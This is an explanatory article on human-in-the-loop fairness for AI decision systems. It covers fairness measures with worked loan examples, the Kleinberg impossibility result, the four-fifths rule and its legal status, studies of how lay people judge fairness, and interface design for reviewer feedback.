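# Human-in-the-loop fairness: how people assess AI outputs and teach a system what they consider fair

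## What human-in-the-loop fairness is, and how fairness is measured

In human-in-the-loop fairness, people judge whether an AI system's outputs are fair, and their judgements are used to change the system. Most of the research concerns systems used to decide who gets a loan, which vacancies a job seeker sees or which families a child-welfare agency investigates. The people judging may be applicants, caseworkers, managers or members of the public. They are usually called stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in the decisions, and many are lay users, without training in AI or fairness measures. "Fair" has no agreed technical meaning, so whether their judgements have made a system fairer depends on which measure is used or who is asked.

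Suppose a lender's model rejects a loan application. A reviewer sees the applicant's income, debts and employment, and how much each counted in the decision. A short employment history counted against the applicant, who has just qualified as a nurse. The reviewer marks the rejection as unfair and lowers the weight on length of employment. The lender adds the correction to its training data, retrains the model and compares the new decisions with the old ones. Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) built a similar loop in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*. Their participants browsed 1,000 loan applications, each shown with the model's decision and confidence, and marked as many as they liked as fair or unfair. They could also adjust the feature weights, which determine how much each input, such as income, counts.

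The loop has five stages. The system shows a decision with an explanation, and a person judges it. The interface turns that judgement into something a model can use, such as a corrected label or a new weight. The developer then updates the model, and someone checks how the update affected fairness and accuracy. A fault in an early stage undermines the later ones. For example, if the explanation is wrong, the reviewer will object to reasons that the model never used. The timing of the check can also vary. In their first study, Taka and colleagues collected feedback from 58 people and retrained the models afterwards; in their second, 66 people saw the effect on fairness while they were still giving feedback.

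A loan officer who overrides the model and approves the nurse changes that decision but not the model, so the next applicant with the same file is still rejected. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) applies the term "human-in-the-loop" to approaches that modify the model to bring it closer to a person's feedback, which is the sense used here. Feedback can also change the model without changing the decision that prompted it. Taka and colleagues trained their original model on 70,000 past cases, and adding a single correction could easily leave the nurse's rejection in place. Many corrections of the same kind might shift decisions about people whose files no reviewer opened.

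### Why developers ask people at all

Taka and colleagues counted more than 20 fairness measures, and Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, put the number above 50. Many of these measures cannot be satisfied at the same time, and Verheyden and colleagues call the choice among them a value judgement that depends on the domain.

AI specialists or compliance staff usually make that choice. They pick a protected attribute (a characteristic such as gender, age or nationality on which the law restricts unequal treatment), then a measure, then a threshold for acceptable inequality. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, found little guidance behind these choices, which often follow legal requirements or the organisation's habits. They argue for involving the people affected by the decisions,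 partly because a single number rarely expresses what people mean by fairness, and existing measures miss nuances that only those people can supply. They also cite evidence that experts rely on group statistics, which are easier to compute, while lay people give more weight to how a system treats individuals, or want both considered.

### One model, several verdicts

Whether a model is judged fair can depend on the measure used. Suppose a lender's model decides on 100 loan applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

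| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 50 |
| Of these, accepted | 54 | 35 |
| Applicants who would default | 40 | 50 |
| Of these, accepted | 16 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 70/100 = 0.70 | 45/100 = 0.45 |
| True positive rate | 54/60 = 0.90 | 35/50 = 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 16/40 = 0.40 | 10/50 = 0.20 |
| Precision | 54/70 = 0.77 | 35/45 = 0.78 |

The demographic parity ratio is the lowest group acceptance rate divided by the highest. A ratio of 1 means all groups are accepted at the same rate. Here the ratio is 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. Some studies call this kind of ratio disparate impact.

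The equal opportunity difference compares loan approval rates only among applicants who would repay. Group A's creditworthy applicants get a loan 90% of the time and group B's 70% of the time, a gap of 0.2, where 0 would be equality. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the underlying criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*: people who pay back their loans should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. Their stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. The average odds difference measures departures from equalized odds by averaging the gap in true positive rates (0.2) and the gap in false positive rates (also 0.2 here), which again gives 0.2. If one gap favoured group A and the other favoured group B, an average that kept the signs could be zero despite both gaps.

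Precision, the share of accepted applicants who repay, is almost the same for the two groups, at 0.77 and 0.78. A lender that looked only at the loans it had made would therefore see little difference between the groups. The same model is fair by this measure and unfair by three others, even though all four are calculated correctly.

All four are measures of group fairness, which compares outcomes or error rates between groups, and each has its critics. Hardt and colleagues raised two objections to demographic parity, both visible in the example. First, the lender could raise the ratio to a perfect 1 by accepting 25 more people from group B, all of whom would default, while turning away 15 who would have repaid. Second, a model that made no errors would accept only the 60 and the 50 who would repay, and so would score only 50/60, or 0.83.

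Equal opportunity avoids both objections, but it requires knowing which applicants would repay, and a lender learns this only about the people it accepted. It has to guess about the rest, and if its past rejections were biased, the guess may be too. Demographic parity has the advantage of not requiring this information.

The lender cannot fix every measure at once by giving group B the same true and false positive rates as group A. With those rates, it accepts 45 of the 50 people in group B who would repay and 20 of the 50 who would default. Both odds measures fall to zero, but the demographic parity ratio rises only to 0.93. Precision, the only measure that was equal before, drops to 45/65, or 0.69, in group B, compared with 0.77 in group A.

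The problem arises because the groups repay at different rates, 60% and 50%. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved more generally that a model that gives each person a probability can meet three fairness conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning equal shares of people who repay. The first condition is calibration, under which about 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 in each group should repay, for example. The other two are balance conditions, which require that people who repay have the same average score in both groups, and that people who default do too.

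The reason fits in a few lines. Let p be the share of a group that repays, y the average score of its repayers and x the average score of its defaulters. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p:

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, and so (1 − p)·x = p·(1 − y).

Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. The equation then requires p to be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1). Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that satisfying the conditions approximately requires p to be nearly the same in both groups or prediction to be nearly perfect.

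Critics of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Later analyses found that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. The two sides of the dispute were using different measures of fairness, the critics error rates and the later analyses calibration.

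The theorem holds however the scores are produced, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that it applies to human decision-makers as well as algorithms. Reviewers in the loop can say which inequality they mind most, but their feedback cannot make a system satisfy all the measures at once while base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

### Single applicants, and how the decision comes about

Comparisons between groups also miss the content of each application, which reviewers often care about. Hardt and colleagues pointed out that measures like theirs use only the decision, the true outcome and the group. Situations with different causes can therefore produce identical statistics, even though people might judge them differently.

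Individual fairness starts from single people and requires that similar people receive similar outcomes. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the idea its mathematical form. They assume a distance d between any two applicants, near 0 for people who are alike in the respects that matter to the decision, and let the model accept each applicant with some probability. For a yes-or-no decision, one version of their rule is

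|P(accept x) − P(accept y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Suppose two applicants have nearly the same income, debts and payment record, and the distance between them is 0.05. If the model accepts one with probability 0.80, it must accept the other with a probability between 0.75 and 0.85. One weakness of the rule is that a lender that rejects everybody obeys it. The harder problem is deciding how to measure distance, such as how similar a nurse with six months in the job is to a clerk with six years. Dwork and colleagues conceded that justifying a distance was among the most challenging parts of their framework. They wanted it to be public and open to argument, perhaps imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation.

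In practice, most tools use a simpler score called consistency, which is based on how many of an applicant's nearest neighbours in the data received the same decision. Taka and colleagues used the five most similar applicants. The score still depends on a definition of similarity, but that definition is set by the software.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision would stay the same if the person's protected attribute were different. Verheyden and colleagues' dashboard for hiring staff and job seekers uses a simple version, which flips the attribute, say from female to male, and reports how often the recommendation changes. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes a fuller version, which uses a causal model to work out what else about the person would have been different if the attribute were. Suppose a lender rejects a woman because she works part-time. Changing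 only the gender on her form does not change the decision, so the simple test detects no unfairness. But if the causal model includes an effect of gender on her working hours, her counterfactual self works longer, earns more and might get the loan. Whether the lender treated her unfairly then depends on whether gender affects working hours in society, which the loan data cannot settle.

The discussion so far has concerned outcome fairness, which is about who gets what. Procedural fairness is about how a decision is made. A lender might accept foreign workers and other applicants at the same rate even though its model penalises people for being foreign workers, because another input offsets the penalty. The lender would satisfy the outcome measure, but many people would still object to the procedure. Luo and colleagues report that no standard measure of procedural fairness exists; the few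 attempts check whether a model uses inappropriate features, or remove them. Removing a feature does not guarantee fair outcomes, because other inputs can stand in for it, as a postcode often does for ethnicity.

### Where the 0.8 threshold comes from

The usual minimum for a demographic parity ratio is 0.8, a threshold that comes from American hiring. Under the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. For example, if an employer hires 7 of 10 men and 5 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.71, but hiring one more of the women would raise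 it to 0.86.

Computer scientists dropped those qualifications when they put the rule into software. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how they turned an enforcement agency's rule of thumb into a "disparate impact" metric and built it into fairness toolkits. In an American court, disparate impact also involves a suitable comparison population, a causal link to the practice being challenged, and a chance for the employer to show a business need. Courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule. The paper also points out that the metric changes if one counts rejections instead of acceptances. A lender that accepts 90% of one group and 75% of another passes the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.83, although it rejects the second group two and a half times as often.

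The simplification also appears in research on human-in-the-loop fairness. Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021) write in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* that a ratio below 0.8 means discrimination under US law. This overstates the rule even for hiring, and the guidelines do not cover lending.

Their standing in hiring is now in doubt too. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced an opinion by its Office of Legal Counsel (2026) that the commission's disparate-impact guidelines, including the Uniform Guidelines, are unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. However, the National Law Review explained in July that Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, keeps its disparate-impact framework, which private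 plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce. The 0.8 threshold is therefore best read as a convention in a study of loan models.

### Where the idea came from

The method comes from interactive machine learning, in which a person gives feedback, the model updates and the person sees the effect, in short cycles. Taka and colleagues contrast it with active learning, where the system selects the examples for a human to label. In interactive machine learning, people choose what to correct. This seems to suit fairness better, since a system that selects only low-confidence cases may never show a reviewer a high-confidence rejection that they would find outrageous.

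Human-in-the-loop fairness takes its focus on reasons from explanatory debugging, which shows people why a model decided as it did so that they can correct its reasons. Explanatory debugging came with eight principles for designing the interface. The "bugs" were originally mispredictions, but Nakao and colleagues extended the term to "fairness bugs", which are biases that conflict with the user's expectations of fairness.

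A fairness bug is harder to confirm than a misprediction, which people can usually check against a fact, such as whether the borrower repaid. A fairness bug rests only on the user's expectation, and another user may expect the opposite. Taka and colleagues treat stakeholders as "fairness oracles", although in the field that term comes from, an oracle is supposed to know the right answer.

Supporters of involving lay people reply that experts are no better placed to define fairness. Automatic methods for removing bias usually target one measure and a few protected attributes, so whoever sets them up has already chosen a rather narrow definition of fairness. Nakao and colleagues likewise argue that relying only on machine-learning experts ignores what the people affected could contribute. These are persuasive arguments against leaving the matter to experts, but they give less reason to think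 that lay people will judge well. Nakao and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which people tended to rate an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, even if it was biased against particular groups. A lender that consults only the applicants it accepted may well arrive at a different definition of fairness from one that also consults those it rejected.

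## Choosing who judges and what to ask them

A lender that wants people to judge its loan model must first decide whom to ask. It could ask loan applicants, the staff who handle their files, members of the public or its own data scientists. Each group knows something the others do not and has its own reasons for answering as it does.

### Who could judge

People subject to the decisions know about consequences that designers miss. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for setting school start times in Boston, meant to cut bus costs and improve racial equity. Its designers overlooked the extra burden that the new times would have put on families with children at several schools, especially if the parents had low incomes and inflexible working hours. The tool lacked public support and was never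 used.

Applicants also have the most at stake, which gives them a claim to be heard but a motive to favour rules that help them. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) tried to weaken that motive by not telling participants, all potential loan applicants, how the model would rate them. People whom a system has turned down are harder to find. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo and colleagues interviewed 18 people, of whom 12 had obtained a loan and 5 had no experience of loans. One participant recalled a rejection, attributed it to being an immigrant, and wanted the model checked for that kind of bias.

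Domain workers, such as social workers and loan officers, know how the records came about. A social-work student told Cheng and colleagues that fewer adults see children under five because they are not yet at school. More reports about older children therefore don't necessarily mean more abuse. Domain workers also have a personal stake, since the system can affect their workload and they can be blamed when a case goes wrong. But a model trained on an agency's past decisions has learned from people like them, so they may see its patterns as normal.

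The general public is the easiest group to reach in large numbers, and a public agency needs its support. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) paid crowd workers $5 each to judge imaginary algorithms. They concede that these workers had no personal stake in the answer. The workers therefore had no temptation to favour themselves, but they also had one less reason to think hard. The sample was also not typical of the US population, as 74% of the workers were liberal, compared with 33% nationally.

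Technical staff understand fairness measures and know what they can get a model to do, but their employer has an interest in a measure that is easy to calculate and defend. Much credit research uses the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 loan records with 20 features. *I think this is fair* reports that experts working with this dataset often check only age, gender and foreign-worker status, and tend to apply the same measure to every feature they check.

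Dividing the questions among these groups probably makes more sense than looking for one right judge. Data scientists can say which combinations of accuracy and equality are achievable, and caseworkers can say whether a record is misleading. Neither group is well placed to say how much a wrongful rejection harms the person rejected.

### Seven ways to ask

The form of the question determines both how much work the respondent does and what the developer can learn from the answer.

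| Form | Example | Cost to the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a decision | "Is this rejection fair or unfair?" | Small for each file, but the respondent has to read many files |
| Change a feature weight | Lower the weight on length of employment | Guessing how one number will affect every other applicant |
| Correct an explanation | Strike out "only six months in the job" as a reason, because the applicant has just qualified | Understanding the explanation well enough to see what is wrong with it |
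| Compare two people | "Should these two families have the same priority?" | Low if the cases differ in one respect, high if they differ in many |
| Choose between two models | "Which of these algorithms is more discriminatory?" | Many similar rounds |
| Pick or rank measures | "Should groups have equal approval rates or equal error rates?" | Learning what each measure means |
| Choose an operating point | "How much accuracy would you give up to halve the gap between groups?" | Weighing losses to people whose files the respondent never sees |

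Even a simple question can be demanding to answer. The 66 people in the second study by Taka and colleagues had 20 minutes to give feedback. On the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, their average scores were 17.2 out of 21 for mental demand and 17.0 for effort. Many complained of too much information and too little time. The 18 people who wrote their own fairness criteria in the study by Luo and colleagues had a seemingly harder task, but their averages were 11.9 and 10.6. They also had about 95 minutes and a researcher present, which may explain the difference.

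Reviewers who adjust feature weights may not get quite what they asked for, even though weights look like the most exact kind of feedback. Taka and colleagues had to rescale the weights after each change so that they still added up to one. Raising the weight on income therefore lowered the weights on all the other features, including those the reviewer had been content with.

Comparing people becomes harder as the number of differences between them grows. In the child-welfare study, participants comparing cases with many differences experienced what Cheng and colleagues call cognitive overload. Some invented a story about the family to fill gaps in the record. Others counted the differences, including one participant who put a case first because two differences favoured it and only one favoured the other.

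Asking people to choose between models has a different problem, which is that it can take many rounds. Srivastava and colleagues estimated by simulation that identifying the fairness measure a person was following would take at least 600 randomly chosen comparisons. They cut this to about 20 by using a program that chose each comparison based on the person's earlier answers.

In the last form in the table, people pick a point on a trade-off curve. *FAIRPLAI* (Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for this, intended for domain experts, policymakers and heads of organisations. The developer first trains a set of models with different limits on the gap between groups and different levels of privacy protection. The respondent then states a goal using a fixed vocabulary. For example, "equal outcomes across groups" means demographic parity, and a "strict" limit means a gap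 of at most 3 percentage points, a "moderate" one 5 and a "lenient" one 10. The respondent can also set a minimum accuracy. The program discards the models that break these limits, selects the most accurate of the rest and describes it in plain language, for example by stating that approval rates will differ by no more than 5 percentage points. It also records the choice and the reasons for it.

The lender from the earlier example shows what such a description can leave out. Its original gap of 25 points between acceptance rates fails even the lenient limit. Giving group B the error rates of group A reduces the gap to 5 points, which passes as moderate. Accuracy is 76.5% in both versions, but the second makes ten more loans in group B that end in default. A respondent who sees only the gap and the accuracy would not know this. The labels matter too, since the designers decided that 3 points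 is strict.

People with different priorities will also choose different points on the curve. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) calculates which model each of two parties would pick if it could choose alone and accept a loss of up to five percentage points in accuracy. Public safety advocates, assigned a measure of individual fairness, would pick a model that is 94.25% accurate. Civil rights organisations, assigned a measure that compares groups defined by several attributes at once, would pick one that is 96.1% accurate. The calculation does not determine whose choice should prevail.

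### What people answer

Srivastava and colleagues used choices between models for fairness elicitation, which infers a person's fairness measure from their answers to selected questions. They recruited 100 crowd workers for a crime prediction scenario and 100 for a skin cancer prediction scenario. Each test showed ten people, colour-coded by race and gender, with their true outcomes and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. The worker said which algorithm they considered more discriminatory. Demographic parity best fit the answers of 80% of workers in the crime scenario and 73% in the skin cancer scenario. The researchers had expected most people to care about error rates in the first and equal accuracy in the second.

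The display may have encouraged this, because workers saw little besides race, gender, outcomes and predictions, and counting predictions by group is easier than working out error rates. Srivastava and colleagues therefore tried a version that calculated the measures for the workers, with 20 people per scenario. Demographic parity still fitted 17 of the 20 in the crime scenario, but only 9 in the medical one.

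Cheng and colleagues found a different order of preference. They interviewed four parents and eight students on social-work programmes for about 90 minutes each. Five of the students had experience as social workers. The interviews used synthetic records and a setting based on a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps hotline staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Participants said whether a fair algorithm should meet each of three criteria for each of five attributes, including the child's age and the family's race. They supported equalized odds in 66.7% of answers, demographic parity in 43.3%, and leaving the attribute out of the model in 41.7%. These percentages look more precise than a sample of 12 allows, as the 66.7% comes from eight participants who each said yes for all five attributes.

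Their reasons are more informative than the ranking. Half the participants wanted the algorithm to ignore race, and one of them feared that using it would allow systemic racism. Another participant wanted the algorithm to consider race so that families of colour would have priority, arguing that the system should reach those who need help. Priority may not help these families, though, because a high-risk rating can bring support but can also lead to an investigation and the removal of a child.

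The same 12 people compared 14 pairs of cases and were unanimous on one pair, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six put the younger child first and five wanted equal priority. Parents and social-work students did not differ consistently, so the disagreement was not simply between professionals and the public.

In *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues gave lay people the expert's whole job, asking them to choose which features to protect, a fairness measure for each feature, and the most unfairness they would accept. Sessions took nearly two hours, and participants spent about half of that time on measures and limits. The 26 participants in the analysis chose six of the 20 features on average, and the loan amount was the only feature nobody chose. Fifteen participants included whether the applicant had given a telephone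 number, which one called "nonsense" as a basis for a credit decision. Twenty participants used different measures for different features. Across 128 choices, participants picked counterfactual fairness 31 times and a measure of their own 28 times, and they never picked demographic parity.

Participants set strict limits on unfairness. For foreign-worker status under equalized odds, their average limit was 3.2%, whereas experts commonly allow 10% or 20%. But participants lost nothing by asking for very little unfairness, and some relaxed their limits once they considered what was feasible.

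Demographic parity matched the answers of most of Srivastava's respondents, but none of Luo's participants favoured it. The studies differed in subject, with one covering crime and cancer and the other credit, and in almost everything else. The crowd workers' answers could not be matched to counterfactual fairness because the researchers did not include it among the candidate measures. The loan participants could examine 20 features and read about the strengths and limitations of each measure, which may have made the cruder ones less appealing. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time. A developer who cites either result as the public's idea of fairness should therefore also report the question and the available answers.

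People can also object to equality that makes somebody worse off. Srivastava and colleagues asked people which of three algorithms was morally preferable. The most accurate was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, and the most equal was right for 86% of both. Respondents gave more weight to accuracy when the stakes were high, as with skin cancer, than when they were low, as with flu. The researchers interpret this as a preference for accuracy over equality, but somebody who cared only about women would also reject the equal algorithm, because it is less accurate for women too. Most participants in the child-welfare study also opposed lowering accuracy for one group to match another, although some would accept it.

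When people can write their own fairness criteria, many focus on the decision process rather than its outcomes. In *Empowering Affected Individuals*, Luo and colleagues asked 18 participants what fairness meant to them before explaining eight existing measures. The participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen applied an existing measure unchanged, mostly to features that the law does not protect. One of these required equal opportunity for unskilled workers. Eight combined existing measures, and 6 defined new outcome measures. The remaining 18, from 12 people, were procedural. One participant demanded that gender and age have no influence on the decision and that credit history count for more than any other feature. A developer can learn far more from such criteria than from a click on "unfair", but researchers helped participants structure their ideas and wrote code during the session for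 those the software could not handle.

### What a person means by "unfair"

If three reviewers mark the newly qualified nurse's rejection as unfair for different reasons, a system that records only their clicks will store the same answer for all three. The first reviewer thinks she would repay, so the model has made a mistake. The second has looked at her salary and debts, and thinks a lender should base its decision only on what an applicant can afford. The third has no opinion on whether she would repay, but objects to counting a short employment history against somebody who has just qualified.

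Each of these meanings appears in the studies. Some participants interviewed by Cheng and colleagues called a decision unfair because they thought the algorithm had got that case wrong, without comparing it with any other. Taka and colleagues suspect that reviewers based much of their feedback on affordability, since they often adjusted features such as income and property. In *I think this is fair*, 4 of the 30 people recruited held that a fair decision rests on the applicant's real ability to pay. Luo and colleagues left the four out of the main analysis because they were judging how to build the model, not whether its outcomes were fair. The study's findings therefore describe people who already thought about fairness in terms of outcomes.

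A reviewer may also object to reasoning that the model never used. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, propose that people judge a system mainly by their own, often incomplete, understanding of how it works. They have not yet tested the idea, but it would explain how a system can satisfy a formal measure of fairness and still seem unfair to people.

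Taka and colleagues argue against separating unfair decisions from incorrect ones, because such distinctions "only serve to prioritize outcome fairness over procedural fairness". In their view, procedural fairness includes deciding in a logical and correct manner, so a badly reasoned decision is unfair. A developer who discarded the third reviewer's mark as irrelevant would have decided what fairness means before asking anyone. Twelve of 18 people wrote procedural criteria themselves, which supports this argument.

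That is a good reason to keep all three complaints, but they call for different responses. The first reviewer would presumably withdraw the complaint on learning that the nurse had defaulted. The third would still object, but might accept the nurse's rejection if the lender had better reasons for it. Taka and colleagues turned every "unfair" mark into a reversed outcome in the training data, which suits the first reviewer much better than the third. Treating all the complaints alike can therefore also favour outcome fairness, though less visibly.

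More careful wording can separate some of these meanings. After each mark, the interface could ask whether the result was wrong, the reason was wrong, or someone similar was treated better. What respondents see first can also matter. Cheng and colleagues first asked participants how two cases should be treated and hid the algorithm's predictions so that participants formed their own view.

Questions about general principles need at least as much care. When Cheng and colleagues asked whether a fair algorithm should flag equal shares of each group, some participants thought the question was whether equal shares would be enough for fairness. Others thought it was whether fairness requires equal shares, or whether somebody should force the algorithm to produce them. One participant liked similar rates but answered no, because a fair algorithm "does not have to" have them. Taka and colleagues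 asked their 66 participants beforehand how they would judge fairness, and 31 chose a statement that people should receive the same treatment whether or not the law protects them. The researchers classed this as counterfactual fairness, but somebody who wanted equal acceptance rates for men and women, or who wanted gender deleted from the form, could have chosen the same statement.

A reviewer who calls the nurse's rejection incorrect is predicting whether she would have repaid, just as the model did, and no wording of the question can settle who is right. Reviewers who agree about the facts may also disagree about whether a mistake is an injustice, and wording cannot settle that either. Asking for a single reason can also hide part of the answer, since 8 of the 18 people who wrote their own criteria wanted to check both the outcomes and the process.

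## Designing the interface and checking that people understand it

Reviewers base their answers to a lender's questions on what the screen shows them. If the nurse's file shows only her income and the word "rejected", reviewers can't object to the weight given to length of employment. If it shows 26 inputs, four fairness measures and a diagram, a reviewer may overlook that weight, or misread it and correct the wrong thing.

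### Eight principles for explanations and corrections

The most developed advice on such screens comes from explanatory debugging. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) worked out this approach in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, using a program that sorts email into folders. Users correct the program's reasons for choosing a folder instead of just moving the message. Nakao and colleagues list its eight principles, four for explanations and four for feedback.

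| Principle | What the designer should do | On a loan screen |
|---|---|---|
| Be iterative | Explain in small steps, as the person explores | A list shows every decision, and clicking on the nurse's file opens the reasons for her rejection |
| Be sound | Describe the model as it really works | The bar for length of employment shows the weight the model actually used |
| Be complete | Leave out nothing the model uses | The screen lists every input, including the bank's internal credit score |
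| Don't overwhelm | Stay within what a person can take in | The inputs that counted most come first, with the rest one click away |
| Be actionable | Let people correct the explanation itself | The reviewer drags the bar for length of employment |
| Be reversible | Let people undo a correction | A button restores the old weight |
| Honour feedback | Use the correction, and go on using it | The new weight still counts after the lender adds next month's cases |
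| Show incremental changes | Show what each correction did, however little | An arrow beside each file shows how far the chance of acceptance moved |

The more complete and sound an explanation is, the more likely it is to overwhelm people. Explaining a neural network as if it were a simple decision tree makes it easier to follow, but the explanation then describes a different model. Kulesza and colleagues avoided this problem by simplifying the model itself. Their program started with only the ten most informative words, because tests with up to 50 had shown no gain in accuracy. A lender could likewise drop inputs that add nothing, which is better than using them and hiding them from people.

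Acting on feedback is harder for a lender than for an email program, which has one user. One reviewer may raise a weight that another has lowered, and the lender cannot follow both corrections. It can at least tell each reviewer what happened to their correction.

Kulesza and colleagues tested the approach on 77 people with little or no programming experience, who had 30 minutes to teach the program to separate messages about hockey from messages about baseball. Forty saw explanations and could add, remove or reweight words, while the other 37 could only label messages. Each action by the group with explanations improved the program about twice as much as an action by the other group. The group with explanations also scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the program worked, compared with 10.4 for the others, and did not report a heavier workload. However, only their test sheet included a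 list of important words like the one in the program, which may account for part of the gap in scores.

The same test showed that people can overlook a reason displayed on the screen. The number of messages already in each folder affected every prediction, and every explanation included this. People who had seen the explanations still averaged 1.8 points out of 8 on the questions about it.

### What applicants and bank staff asked for

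Nakao and colleagues designed their loan prototype with 12 people who had applied for loans: three in the United States, five in Britain and four in Japan. Each national group attended two online workshops of two hours each. In the first, they discussed four invented applications. In two of these, the bank had accepted a homeowner with a very good credit score who wanted a small loan for a used car, and had rejected someone whose details were almost the same. The researchers included that pair to see how people would react to a decision that looked plainly unfair. In the second, participants went through a clickable mock-up based on what they had asked for.

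Most of the participants' requests were for ways to check the bank's reasoning. They feared that the model used information they could not see, so the prototype lists every input. They wanted to know how close a decision had been, which inputs had counted for or against the applicant, and whether similar people had received a different answer. One participant did not know what a credit score of 921 meant, and the designers added notes on where each value came from. Participants also thought some cases were too ambiguous for a machine to decide, so reviewers can flag a file for a human decision. The prototype could not follow all eight principles because it stored corrections without updating the model, so it could not show their effects.

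In *Towards Responsible AI*, Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise inside an Italian bank, with separate workshops for six loan officers and six data scientists. Both groups examined 1,000 real, anonymised loan applications. Loan officers mostly asked whether each applicant could afford the loan, and pointed out that staff in a small branch know things about customers that aren't in any record. Data scientists preferred group measures and distrusted comparisons between individuals, with one asking, "How do we assess that two people are similar?" The two groups still wanted much the same information, and the researchers built one interface, FairHIL, for both.

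FairHIL has seven components: a choice of fairness measures, an overview, a causal graph, details of each feature, combinations of features, the raw records, and a comparison of applications. Data scientists can choose among five measures, while loan officers get only one, the difference in acceptance rates. Users can also build their own measure from the available features. Seven of the nine data scientists and four of the eight loan officers who later tried FairHIL said they would use this option. Those loan officers would use it mainly to express affordability.

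In those one-hour trials, five of the eight loan officers struggled with the word "target", meaning the outcome the model predicts. Four struggled with "sensitive features", which people often took to mean any feature that mattered a lot to the decision. An officer who reads the term that way might mark income as sensitive, and the interface would then highlight it as a possible source of discrimination.

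### What each component can reveal

Comparing acceptance rates by group is the quickest way to find a gap, such as the 70% for group A and 45% for group B in the earlier example. The rates do not show whether the gap is justified, and people judge that from experience. One loan officer in the FairHIL workshops saw that the bank approved more Italian citizens than foreigners and found "nothing unusual", reasoning that citizens usually earn more. Rates for combinations of features, such as young foreign women, can reveal a disadvantage that is not visible in the separate rates for age, nationality and gender. But combining features soon makes the groups tiny. When Verheyden and colleagues tested an early version of their hiring dashboard with five people, two began interpreting results for a group that was too small for the results to be meaningful, despite a warning. The designers replaced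 those results with the words "not enough data".

Decision confidence helps reviewers find high-confidence rejections and borderline cases, where a small change would have reversed the outcome. The percentage needs a clear label. In the loan prototype, it is the predicted probability of acceptance, so 5% beside a rejection means very high confidence in the rejection, but a reviewer could easily read it as very low confidence.

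The effect of a feature weight depends on the applicant. The loan prototype used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results with a constant, and turns the total s into a probability of acceptance:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Suppose length of employment runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 2. The nurse, at 0.05, gains 0.1 from it, and a clerk with six years in the job, at 0.6, gains 1.2. If everything else in both files comes to −0.5, the nurse's total is −0.4 and the clerk's is 0.7. The nurse's probability is 40%, so the model rejects her, and the clerk's is 67%. A reviewer who wants to help the nurse now lowers the weight to 0.5. Her probability falls to 38% and the clerk's to 45%, so the model rejects them both. Unless the lender refits the rest of the model, this change helps no applicant. The prototype shows the weight as the length of a bar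 and the weight multiplied by the applicant's value as the depth of its colour. This helps a reviewer see what mattered in one file, but to notice this mistake, the reviewer would need to see how the change affects the model's decisions.

People can look for individual unfairness without learning a formula by comparing similar applicants who received different outcomes. All nine data scientists and six of the eight loan officers said they would use FairHIL's version of this comparison. However, participants in the bank's workshops had not understood the similarity score. The score can also hide a relevant difference, because the loan prototype averages the similarity of all the inputs. Two applicants can therefore look nearly identical while differing in the one respect that justifies different decisions.

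Causal graphs draw features as points and the influences between them as arrows, so they can show indirect routes to a decision. One data scientist in the workshops traced a path from gender through the bank's credit risk level to the loan decision, and asked whether that influence was acceptable. A table of weights would show only the last step of that path. But the arrows are estimates. FairHIL uses an algorithm to generate them, and the researchers want domain experts to check them. Other people may not read them as critically. One loan officer took the graph as confirmation of his belief that age mattered more than gender or citizenship.

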